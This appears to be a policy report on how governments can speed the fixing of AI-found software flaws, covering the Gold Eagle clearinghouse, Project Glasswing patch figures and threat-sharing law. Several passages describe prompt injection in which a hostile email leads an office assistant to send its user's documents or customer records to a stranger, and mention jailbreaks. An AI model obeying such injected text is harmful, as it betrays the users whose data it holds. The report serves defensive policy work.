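Government funding would be most useful for testing reports across several companies' models and judging statistical evidence. CISA already sponsors CERT/CC, but CERT/CC can turn down valid reports because it lacks resources. The DEF CON trial also showed how much time experts need to assess such reports.

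A government could also choose an organization to host the coordinator. CERT/CC is a better candidate than a new body because it already receives reports from FLARE-AI and has experience with cases that involve many vendors. Carnegie Mellon University suggests that CERT/CC and FLARE-AI could both send reports to a federal clearinghouse, a role the White House's Gold Eagle now fills. Keeping the coordinator outside government may also reassure researchers who don't want to tell a government agency about an unpatched flaw.

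A standard form would cost little, since FLARE-AI already has one. Public agencies could accept it and use their contracts to make AI suppliers do the same. They would need to keep an email option, because Longpre and colleagues warn that small developers may struggle to process machine-readable reports. The form also isn't yet designed for reporting to regulators.

Governments could set separate default deadlines for acknowledging a report, warning other developers and publishing mitigations, so that the parties wouldn't have to negotiate every case from scratch. A deadline for a patch makes little sense if nobody knows how to write the patch.

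A government can give a coordinator formal authority, as Japan has. IPA's *Reporting Status of Vulnerability-related Information about Software Products and Websites* (2026) explains that IPA, a public agency, collects vulnerability reports under a notice from the economy ministry and has handled them with Japan's national coordination centre, JPCERT/CC, since 2004. Official status may help a coordinator get a vendor's attention, but it doesn't guarantee an answer. CERT/CC notified seven companies about the 2025 jailbreaks without any such mandate over them, and its note has no statement from six. CERT/CC's notes already list which companies have sent a statement. If CISA asked it to record what each company had changed as well, customers could see which products still needed attention.

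## Can a government clearinghouse get flaws fixed faster?

In 2026 AI models began to find flaws in ordinary software much faster than people could fix them. The US government responded in July with a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which collects and checks vulnerability reports, removes duplicates, ranks the rest and sends them to people who can fix the flaws. This could save those people some work and direct them to the worst flaws first. But Gold Eagle can't make anyone write a patch, and much of the delay in fixing open-source software comes from a shortage of people to write patches.

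### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so they could search their own code before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that these partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

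Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic said the patch count was low because most reports were recent, some maintainers had probably issued fixes without announcing them, and the system for handling flaws was already overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include patched flaws, so it is a poor guide to how long the rest would take.

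Companies fixed flaws in their own products faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Business customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable model. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to the fact that businesses can change their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for a volunteer.

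Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with running totals for the open-source work. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserves the May figures for flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

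The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled to 4,458. Not all of these need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, so some of those reports may be false alarms.

Possible flaws can also wait for human review before they reach maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws, and roughly 28,000 had been neither reviewed nor reported directly. Anthropic calls this review the step that limits the whole process. A clearinghouse with enough staff could shorten the wait, but every real flaw it confirmed would then join the maintainers' queue.

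### Disputes over the Glasswing figures

VulnCheck, a security company that sells vulnerability data, has been the most critical of the project. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of the flaws. It also reported that only 217 of Anthropic's 37,966 findings were marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated that figure.

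The comparison is unfair to the project because nobody had told maintainers about most of the 37,966. The 217 fixes also come from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings, while its dashboard gives 629. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger between September and November, but the dashboard's total rose by 208 from the 421 patches that *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported for early September. Anthropic could resolve the discrepancy by reconciling the ledger with the dashboard.

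Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also concludes that some of the criticism is valid and some rests on a misreading of the figures. He points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, since partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may patch their own products quietly.

Some of VulnCheck's other evidence is stronger. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

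Maintainers can also end up doing the checking. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched in October. The service sends AI reports to projects that opt in, without human review first. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published their verdicts on 25 such reports. They confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected the other 19. By contrast, outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Curl is too heavily studied to be typical, and the firms' figure includes real bugs that a maintainer may decline to fix. Still, a maintainer checking curl's batch would have spent most of that time on reports that needed no security patch.

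The time available to fix flaws is also getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait before Anthropic publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The 30-day limit takes effect in 2027. Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026).

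### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It combines stronger defences for government computers with voluntary cooperation from AI companies. The order directs the military and the agencies that run national security systems to prioritise cyber defence, and CISA to issue directives to civilian agencies. It also expands hiring of security specialists, seeks grant money for AI tools that detect flaws, sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and makes prosecuting AI-assisted hacking a priority. Under one section, developers may give the government early access to powerful models, but that section expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

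Section 2(d) created the clearinghouse. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form one, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, and "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". The clearinghouse has three jobs:

- to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, so that participants don't all search the same code;
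- to discover and validate vulnerabilities;
- to coordinate and rank repairs, and help distribute the patches.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funds for the clearinghouse.

The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) as implementing it. The White House announcement (2026) mentions open-source partners and infrastructure companies but names none of them. In *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), SC Media expected Anthropic to take part and reported that the administration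 had either not decided or not disclosed which agency would manage the initiative day to day.

### The route a report takes

Gold Eagle uses an existing system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). CISA sponsors VINCE, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the parent of CERT/CC, hosts it.

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* lets someone who finds a bug submit it through VINCE, anonymously if they like. Gold Eagle then helps validate the report and compares it with others, because several companies may have scanned the same library that week.

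In the next step, automation and AI would analyse and prioritise reports before they reach CERT/CC, a spokesman for the institute told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). If the report qualifies for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in VINCE, and CERT/CC can contact the library's maintainers and agree on a publication date. Once the maintainers release a patch, the clearinghouse should tell the people who run products that contain the library.

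The government has described the early steps in more detail than the later ones. CISA's fact sheet of 14 August, as reported by Jamison (2026) in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, covers receiving reports, validating them and removing duplicates. It presents Gold Eagle as a supplement to what companies already do. The order's larger promises, to coordinate scanning and get patches to users, would need many more people to cooperate.

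There is little public evidence of results. At launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, urged the government to record a baseline immediately so that people could later tell whether the programme had helped. The most useful baseline would be the time from report to patch for similar flaws inside and outside the programme. The number of reports received would be less useful because it would mostly measure the amount of AI scanning.

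### Whether it accepts flaws in AI systems

Gold Eagle was built for flaws that AI finds in software. The order refers to "software vulnerabilities", and neither it nor the launch announcement mentions weaknesses in AI systems. The Congressional Research Service's broader description, a clearinghouse for "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats", could mislead a reader.

Nothing in the order excludes AI systems either. The law that CISA works under defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of "hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control. The library bug clearly qualifies. A prompt injection that makes an office assistant send its user's documents to a stranger very probably does too. A jailbreak that only produces dangerous advice is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether a model's trained refusals count as a security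 control.

In practice, a report on any of the three can enter through VINCE, because CERT/CC already handles AI cases and published a note on jailbreaks in 2025. But the published descriptions of Gold Eagle include no commitment to act on the harder reports, and they don't mention testing a jailbreak repeatedly or on other companies' models. CISA could clear this up by publishing a paragraph on which AI flaws the clearinghouse accepts and which it passes straight to CERT/CC's specialists.

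### What removing duplicates saves

Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, and three companies scan it independently. Each finds 60, so the maintainers receive 180 reports. The chance that all three companies miss a given flaw is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, so the reports cover about 94 distinct flaws. The other 86 reports are duplicates.

Now suppose it takes two hours to check a report and ten hours to fix a flaw. The maintainers' work would be as follows.

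| | Hours checking | Hours fixing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clearinghouse | 360 | 940 | 1,300 |
| Duplicates removed | 188 | 940 | 1,128 |
| Duplicates removed and every report validated | 0 | 940 | 940 |

Removing duplicates cuts the maintainers' work by 13%, and adding full validation brings the reduction to 28%. This is worthwhile, especially for volunteers, but most of the work remains. The reduction would be larger if many reports were false, as with curl, and smaller if the maintainers could spot duplicates at a glance.

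Ranking could matter more. If ten of the 94 flaws are dangerous and the maintainers have time for only 30, they would fix about three of the dangerous ones by working in random order and all ten with a perfect ranking. Real rankings are much less reliable, as shown by the gap between Claude's severity ratings and the maintainers'. A government can improve them with information that scanners and volunteers lack, such as which flaws foreign hackers are looking for and which hospitals run the software.

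In the example, about 65 of the 94 flaws are found by at least two of the companies. An attacker with a similar model would probably find those too, so a clearinghouse should count duplicate reports before merging them and give the flaws they describe higher priority.

That also complicates the order's aim of coordinating scans. If the three companies divided the code and each still found 60% of the flaws in its share, they would save computing time but find only 60 flaws in total, not 94. They could use the saved time to search more deeply, and overlap is worth less if their models all find the same flaws. Even so, coordination makes most sense where two government agencies would otherwise run much the same scan, which Moussouris thought the most realistic case. Researchers outside the programme will still scan whatever they want.

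Duplicates are common even among one finder's reports. Anthropic's totals for reported flaws fell in November because many of its reports turned out to duplicate each other (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). VulnCheck counted two duplicates in the ledger in September and about 1,670 by November. Anthropic had to find these itself. A central body with reports from many companies should catch some duplicates that no single company could see.

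### What critics think it can't do

Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order them. A vendor that ignores a report faces the same pressure as before, mainly from its customers and from CERT/CC's practice of publishing flaws after 45 days. The government has some leverage that a private hub lacks, because CISA can direct federal agencies to patch and those agencies can choose other suppliers.

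Most reports also won't reach the clearinghouse first. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that people who find flaws would go to it when they knew something needed national coordination. He also thought worries about false reports were somewhat out of date, because users of Mythos and similar models had become much better at telling real flaws from invented ones. Curl's experience suggests that this depends on whether people check their findings before reporting them.

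Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for a government body because he thought the private sector was doing a great job. Several industry hubs had opened in the preceding months: IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena. These could do much of the checking and merging. But if each hub receives only its own members' reports, a maintainer can still get reports of the same flaw from all three, so the case for a public body is stronger if it connects the hubs than if it competes with them.

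Experts most supported the last step, telling users about patches and what to do when they can't install them. For example, a water company that can't update an old control system could disconnect it from the internet. Software companies have less reason to give such advice about other firms' products, and they know less about the threats. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* that CISA dropped its weekly lists of new flaws in September to focus on the most important ones.

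### A store of unpatched flaws

A database of serious, unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for criminals and foreign governments. As Moussouris put it, why hack more than a thousand projects and companies "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place?" The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about sensitive AI and threat data in federal systems.

When Gold Eagle opened, the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media. Companies therefore had to decide whether to take part without public terms on who could see a report or how long the government would keep it. The Record reported that a senior official cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as the basis for the programme. That law gives companies some legal protection when they share warnings, but it does not prevent hackers from breaking into the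 database.

Some of this risk already existed, because VINCE held unpatched flaws, as large vendors do. The risk grows with the number of flaws stored in one place and how long they stay there. A clearinghouse can reduce both by passing reports on quickly and deleting exploit details once the vendor has confirmed the flaw.

A clearinghouse needs reports that it can read in order to recognise duplicates. Anthropic's public ledger lists a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the text of the report. The hash lets Anthropic show later that it had the finding on a certain date, without revealing the flaw in the meantime. But any change in the text produces a completely different hash, so the hashes of two companies' reports on the same flaw wouldn't match.

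### Whether agencies could keep a flaw for themselves

The NSA has a consulting role in Gold Eagle, and its parent department helps run the programme. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and it can use unpatched flaws to do so. A company might reasonably worry that reporting a flaw to get it fixed would help the NSA exploit it.

The US government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies, including the CIA, the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, say whether they have an interest in it. A board of their representatives then weighs the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations and law enforcement against how many people use the product,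 how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage it could do.

The charter favours disclosure unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in keeping the flaw secret. If the board decides to disclose, the vendor should normally hear within seven working days. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the decision at least once a year. Agreements with foreign or private partners can limit what the government discloses, and outsiders can't check individual decisions. The government has said that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept secret.

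Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention this process or restrict what agencies may do with the clearinghouse's reports. If the finder has also told the vendor, an agency can't keep the flaw secret for long, though it could exploit the flaw until users install the patch. Flaws that the government discovers itself are a greater concern, because people outside the government may not know that they exist. Section 2(d) directs the clearinghouse to discover vulnerabilities as well as receive reports of them.

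A published rule could deal with most of this. The government could promise to send every flaw that Gold Eagle receives or finds to the vendor within a few days, and to bar intelligence and military agencies from exploiting it in the meantime. The agencies would lose little by giving up flaws that outsiders report, since those should soon be patched. They would lose more by giving up flaws the government finds itself, and would probably resist including those in the promise. But the programme depends on volunteers, so it has to persuade them that reporting a flaw is safe.

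### The Treasury's lead and CISA's capacity

Finance ministries rarely lead work on software flaws. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, so the Treasury has close contact with some of the organisations most affected. But Moussouris argued that vulnerability coordination depends on trust, and that researchers and vendors have built that trust with CERT/CC and CISA over decades. The Treasury has no comparable relationships outside finance.

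Having the Treasury in charge may change little for researchers, because reports still go through VINCE and CERT/CC still talks to vendors. It may matter more when officials set priorities or ask for money. An analyst could have to choose between working on a flaw in a payment system and one in a dialysis machine, and the Treasury knows much more about payments.

Stamos wanted the government to restaff CISA instead, because Congress had given it this job. Axios reported in June 2025 that about 1,000 people, nearly a third of CISA's staff, had left since January. A Department of Homeland Security plan for a government shutdown counted 2,540 employees at the end of May, down from roughly 3,400 at the start of the year. Those figures are more than a year old and cover the whole agency, so they can't show how many people now work on vulnerabilities. Stamos also complained that the administration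 had ended an important way of working with industry and frozen many partnerships with infrastructure operators.

CERT/CC's capacity may be the tighter constraint. Moussouris thought it lacked the analysts for a programme of this size, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait weeks or months unless it got more money. Such a delay would defeat the clearinghouse's purpose. If Anthropic sent a serious flaw to the clearinghouse and the maintainer on the same day, the company's new 30-day limit could expire before an analyst opened the report.

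Funding more analysts at CERT/CC would help whichever department ran Gold Eagle, whereas moving it from the Treasury to CISA wouldn't add any. More analysts would also help with AI vulnerabilities, which take longer to validate.

### Paying for the repairs

The alternative is to spend the money on maintainers. In August 2026 Anthropic set up the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in credits for using its models. The fund followed $4 million in direct donations, according to SecurityWeek. TNW (2026) reported that the grants would pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways other projects can copy, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack.

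Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but not for the maintainer's time to review it, test it and answer complaints when it breaks something. Anthropic also works with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and sort bug reports. That is closer to what overloaded volunteers need, but someone still has to fix the bugs.

Governments can pay people directly to maintain software. Germany's government-funded Sovereign Tech Agency has done this for widely used open-source software since 2022. Such a fund can support a library that thousands of companies use but none feels responsible for. It can also pay for routine upkeep, which prevents some flaws and keeps someone who knows the code available.

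Paying for fixes needn't cost an enormous amount. If each of the 4,458 unpatched reports from Anthropic needed 40 hours of work at $100 an hour, the total would be about $18 million. The hours and the rate are invented, some of those reports need no patch, and other companies' reports would raise the total. Finding people to do the work is harder than funding it, because someone new to the code may take weeks to understand what its maintainer could repair in an afternoon.

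Paying maintainers a fee for each patch rewards them for splitting one repair into several or starting with the easy ones. A part-time salary avoids that, but someone has to judge whether the work is good. To avoid replacing private money, a fund could require large commercial users to match its grants. It could cover the full cost only for projects that serve the public but have no wealthy users.

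A clearinghouse and a maintainers' fund would work better together. The fund could use Gold Eagle's rankings to choose the most urgent repairs, and warnings to maintainers could come with an offer of paid help. If the government can afford only one, the Glasswing figures suggest choosing the fund for open-source software, because maintainers already have thousands of reports to work through. The clearinghouse is more useful for commercial products, whose makers can pay their own engineers but may not know which of their customers are most at risk. For AI systems, a fund would help with bugs in the open-source libraries that load and run models. It would help much less with prompt injection, which has no known complete fix.

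## How can government help companies share warnings with one another?

A clearinghouse sends reports of flaws to the people who can fix them. Companies that use AI also need warnings from one another about attacks already under way, especially when no fix exists and each company has to limit the damage itself. Governments can reduce the legal risk of sharing these warnings and support the groups that circulate them. The US has done both for ordinary cyberattacks for years. It has also planned a special centre for attacks on AI systems, but the centre doesn't appear to have opened. The main law protecting companies that share warnings has depended on short extensions since 2025.

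### Why a company may keep quiet

Suppose a prompt injection makes a bank's office assistant send customer records to a stranger. The bank's security team now knows which wording worked and which setting would have stopped it. This information would help other companies with similar assistants, but the bank may prefer not to share it. Customers could use the warning in court as evidence that the bank knew about the weakness, and other customers might leave if the news got out. Regular talks with other banks could look like collusion, for instance if they all dropped the same supplier. Writing the warning also takes staff time, and most of the benefit goes to competitors.

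An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership organization that usually serves one industry, such as finance or water. A member reports an attack to the ISAC's staff, who can check the report, remove the company's name and pass it to other members in confidence. This protects the company's reputation fairly well. Members also receive warnings in return, which offsets some of the disadvantage of helping competitors. Keeping the discussion to security reduces the antitrust risk. An ISAC offers the least protection against lawsuits, because a promise of confidentiality doesn't stop customers from suing.

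Removing names may also work less well for AI developers. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a description of how an attack got past the safeguards may be enough to identify the company.

Delaying a warning exposes more companies to attack because attackers reuse methods that work. Suppose an attacker uses the same prompt injection on two more members of an ISAC each day for 20 days. If a warning goes out at the end of day 5, ten companies have already been hit. If half of the remaining 30 act on the warning, 15 avoid the attack. If the first victim's lawyers take another week to approve the report, 24 companies will have been hit before the warning goes out, and only eight will avoid the attack.

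Participants in the 2022 workshop found that no trusted forum of this kind existed for AI.

### The plan for an AI-ISAC

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, create an AI-ISAC. The AI-ISAC would "promote the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" among operators of critical infrastructure, the systems that people and the economy depend on. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. AI companies would probably use it to exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert hospitals or power companies.

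In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo on the AI information-sharing centre was still moving through the government, with several options open and no launch date. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Andersen didn't want the government to accidentally duplicate private groups, and he hoped to design the centre well enough that companies wouldn't feel they needed to start a rival.

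The government doesn't appear to have opened the centre since then. A private body at the Kennedy Space Center has used the same name, AI-ISAC, since October 2025, when EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (2025) announced it. Nothing suggests that this is the centre the White House asked for.

### A new centre or the existing ones

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's ISAC, thinks the government should share warnings about AI through existing ISACs instead of creating a new one for AI. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing and malware don't have their own ISACs. Officials can already send warnings to existing ISACs through trusted channels. Each ISAC knows how a threat affects its industry, and a national council connects them.

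IT-ISAC has an interest in keeping this work, but its argument is strong for attacks that use AI as a tool. For example, a bank defends itself against fake emails written by a model in much the same way as against those written by a person.

The argument is weaker for attacks on AI systems. One prompt injection may work on assistants at a bank, a hospital and a water company, and the developer of the model behind all three may not belong to any of their ISACs. The warning then has to pass between several centres and also reach the developer. A single centre could shorten that route and employ specialists to judge such reports. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) also argues for a new body, an "AI threat fusion center".

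Industries can set up such centres without government help, and AI developers could do so too. In May 2026 eight large communications companies, including AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, formed their own ISAC to deal with AI-driven attacks, according to BriefGlance's *Telecom Giants Unite, Form C2 ISAC to Fight AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2026).

Public money matters more for members that can't pay much. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) describes how US state and local governments have taken on more of their own defence after changes in federal support for their ISAC. Many have fewer than five dedicated security staff. The new pilot with OpenAI uses AI to find weaknesses and prioritize fixes. It may help with ordinary flaws, but it isn't a channel for warnings about AI systems.

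Another proposal is to make AI the 17th official sector of critical infrastructure, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation called for this in August 2026. AI companies would get federal threat intelligence and help after an attack, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, predicted that agencies would fight over which of them should lead. Official status would not guarantee useful warnings, since Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, said the existing sectors were "all over the place" in how well they functioned.

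Paying an existing centre, such as IT-ISAC, to hire a few AI specialists and pass their warnings to the other industries would probably be cheaper and faster than opening a separate one. This would work only if the main developers joined. If they refused, DHS would have a better reason to open a separate centre.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with legal risks that an ISAC can't remove by itself. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the federal government. A cyber threat indicator is information that describes or identifies a threat, such as the address of a malicious website or a new method of attack. A defensive measure is a way to detect, prevent or reduce a threat.

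*The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, lists the main protections for companies that share information in the way the Act allows. Nobody can successfully sue them for sharing it, the exchange doesn't violate antitrust law, and the information is exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, also lists protection from regulatory enforcement. In return, companies must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

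These protections apply only to sharing a warning. The bank's customers couldn't sue it for telling other banks about the prompt injection, but they could still sue it for losing their records. The Act also doesn't let rivals fix prices or divide up customers while they discuss security.

DHS runs a programme called Automated Indicator Sharing that sends indicators directly between organisations' computers. Most of the indicators come from government agencies. The programme suits things that software can match exactly, such as a malicious web address. It is less suited to prompt injection, because attackers can reword the text. A useful warning about prompt injection has to describe the method and the settings that limit the damage, and people usually have to write and read it.

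### How the Act applies to AI flaws

The Act doesn't mention AI, so companies have to fit each case into its general definitions. The bug in a library that loads AI models fits easily, because it is an ordinary software flaw. A company could share the bug and the doctored file as indicators, and the patch as a defensive measure.

A prompt injection against an office assistant very probably qualifies too, because the hostile email is a method of getting data without permission and limiting the assistant's access is a defensive measure. Privacy is more likely to be the problem, because the most useful evidence may be a full log of what the assistant read and did, which could include other people's emails. Someone has to decide which parts of the log other companies need before it is shared.

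A jailbreak that only produces dangerous advice fits the Act much less well because, as under the CVE rules, it doesn't clearly threaten a computer system or its data. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, and jailbreaking a chatbot may fall into that category. The case for protection is stronger if the jailbreak lets an attacker break into someone else's computers.

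Developers can still share jailbreaks that fall outside the Act, but they can't count on its immunity. This matters most for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that Congress should add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), experts told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools.

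An amendment could explicitly cover prompt injection, model theft and jailbreaks that could cause serious harm. It should stay narrow, because a general exemption for "AI safety information" might give companies legal immunity for exchanging large numbers of private conversations. Privacy was already a main concern when Congress debated the Act in 2015.

### A law on short extensions

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, at the end of September 2025. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress then extended it to the end of September 2026, and later to 11 December.

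On 8 December 2026, three days before the Act was due to expire, the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend it again and fund the government through 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). If Congress passes neither that bill nor another extension, the Act's protections will lapse for a third time.

Most of those involved want a longer renewal. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked for an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long-term renewal to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a ten-year extension,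 to take over the committee in 2027.

Sharing remains legal during a lapse, but new exchanges aren't protected. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, advised that earlier exchanges keep their protection. In *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026), Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs said that some organisations stopped sharing altogether during the 2025 lapse, but he named none of them. Daniel hasn't seen "too much change", though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more.

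Daniel's account is somewhat credible because he wants Congress to renew the Act, so he has no obvious reason to play down the harm. It casts doubt on the Congressional Research Service's warning that information exchange and the market for some security services "may collapse" without the Act. But companies expected Congress to renew it soon, so the two short lapses are weak evidence of what would happen if the Act ended permanently.

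Daniel favours a medium-term renewal of the current text, which would give Congress time to update it for AI. A ten-year renewal would offer companies more certainty, and Congress could still amend the definitions at any point, but lawmakers may never do so without a deadline. If the law lapses, contracts could replace some of its protection. For instance, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests that the terms for joining Gold Eagle could promise confidentiality. But a contract can't protect a company from lawsuits by people who never signed it.

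### Other channels

In January 2025, CISA published an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which it developed with companies and other agencies after running two simulated AI incidents in 2024. The playbook lists what to include in a voluntary report about an attack or flaw and explains how CISA will pass the information on. It could save time for a company that has already decided to report, but it gives a reluctant company no new protection. It also depends on CISA having people to read the reports, and the agency has lost many of its staff.

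In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in advanced AI. Its members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers jailbreaks more directly than the 2015 Act does, but it leaves out non-member developers and most companies that use AI models. Members share privately, so outsiders can't tell how much they exchange. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence in 2026 that developers passed the flaw reports they received to competitors, which suggests that the agreement hasn't yet made such sharing routine. Information about a model's dangerous capabilities probably isn't a threat indicator under the Act either, so members may lack the Act's antitrust protection when they discuss it.

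In July 2026, DHS also created a new forum for talking to infrastructure operators, ANCHOR-CI, which CISA manages. It replaced the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which DHS ended in March 2025. The official notice, summarised in Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026), sets up councils for particular sectors, regions and industries, and for problems that cross sectors. These councils can discuss threats and advise the Secretary of Homeland Security. Hayden told CyberScoop that CISA can use ANCHOR-CI to call meetings quickly about new threats.

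ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protections that companies had under the old council, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Companies may therefore be unwilling to discuss their own incidents in its meetings, particularly if the 2015 Act lapses. Kolasky said in August that it was still unclear whether the new councils would improve on the old ones. The new councils don't appear to have published anything on AI vulnerabilities so far.

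In October 2026 President Trump announced a White House AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that it would coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. At a meeting on 12 November, members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed standards for how AI developers should report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report of the meeting, noted that the task force had not adopted any rule or new legal protection.

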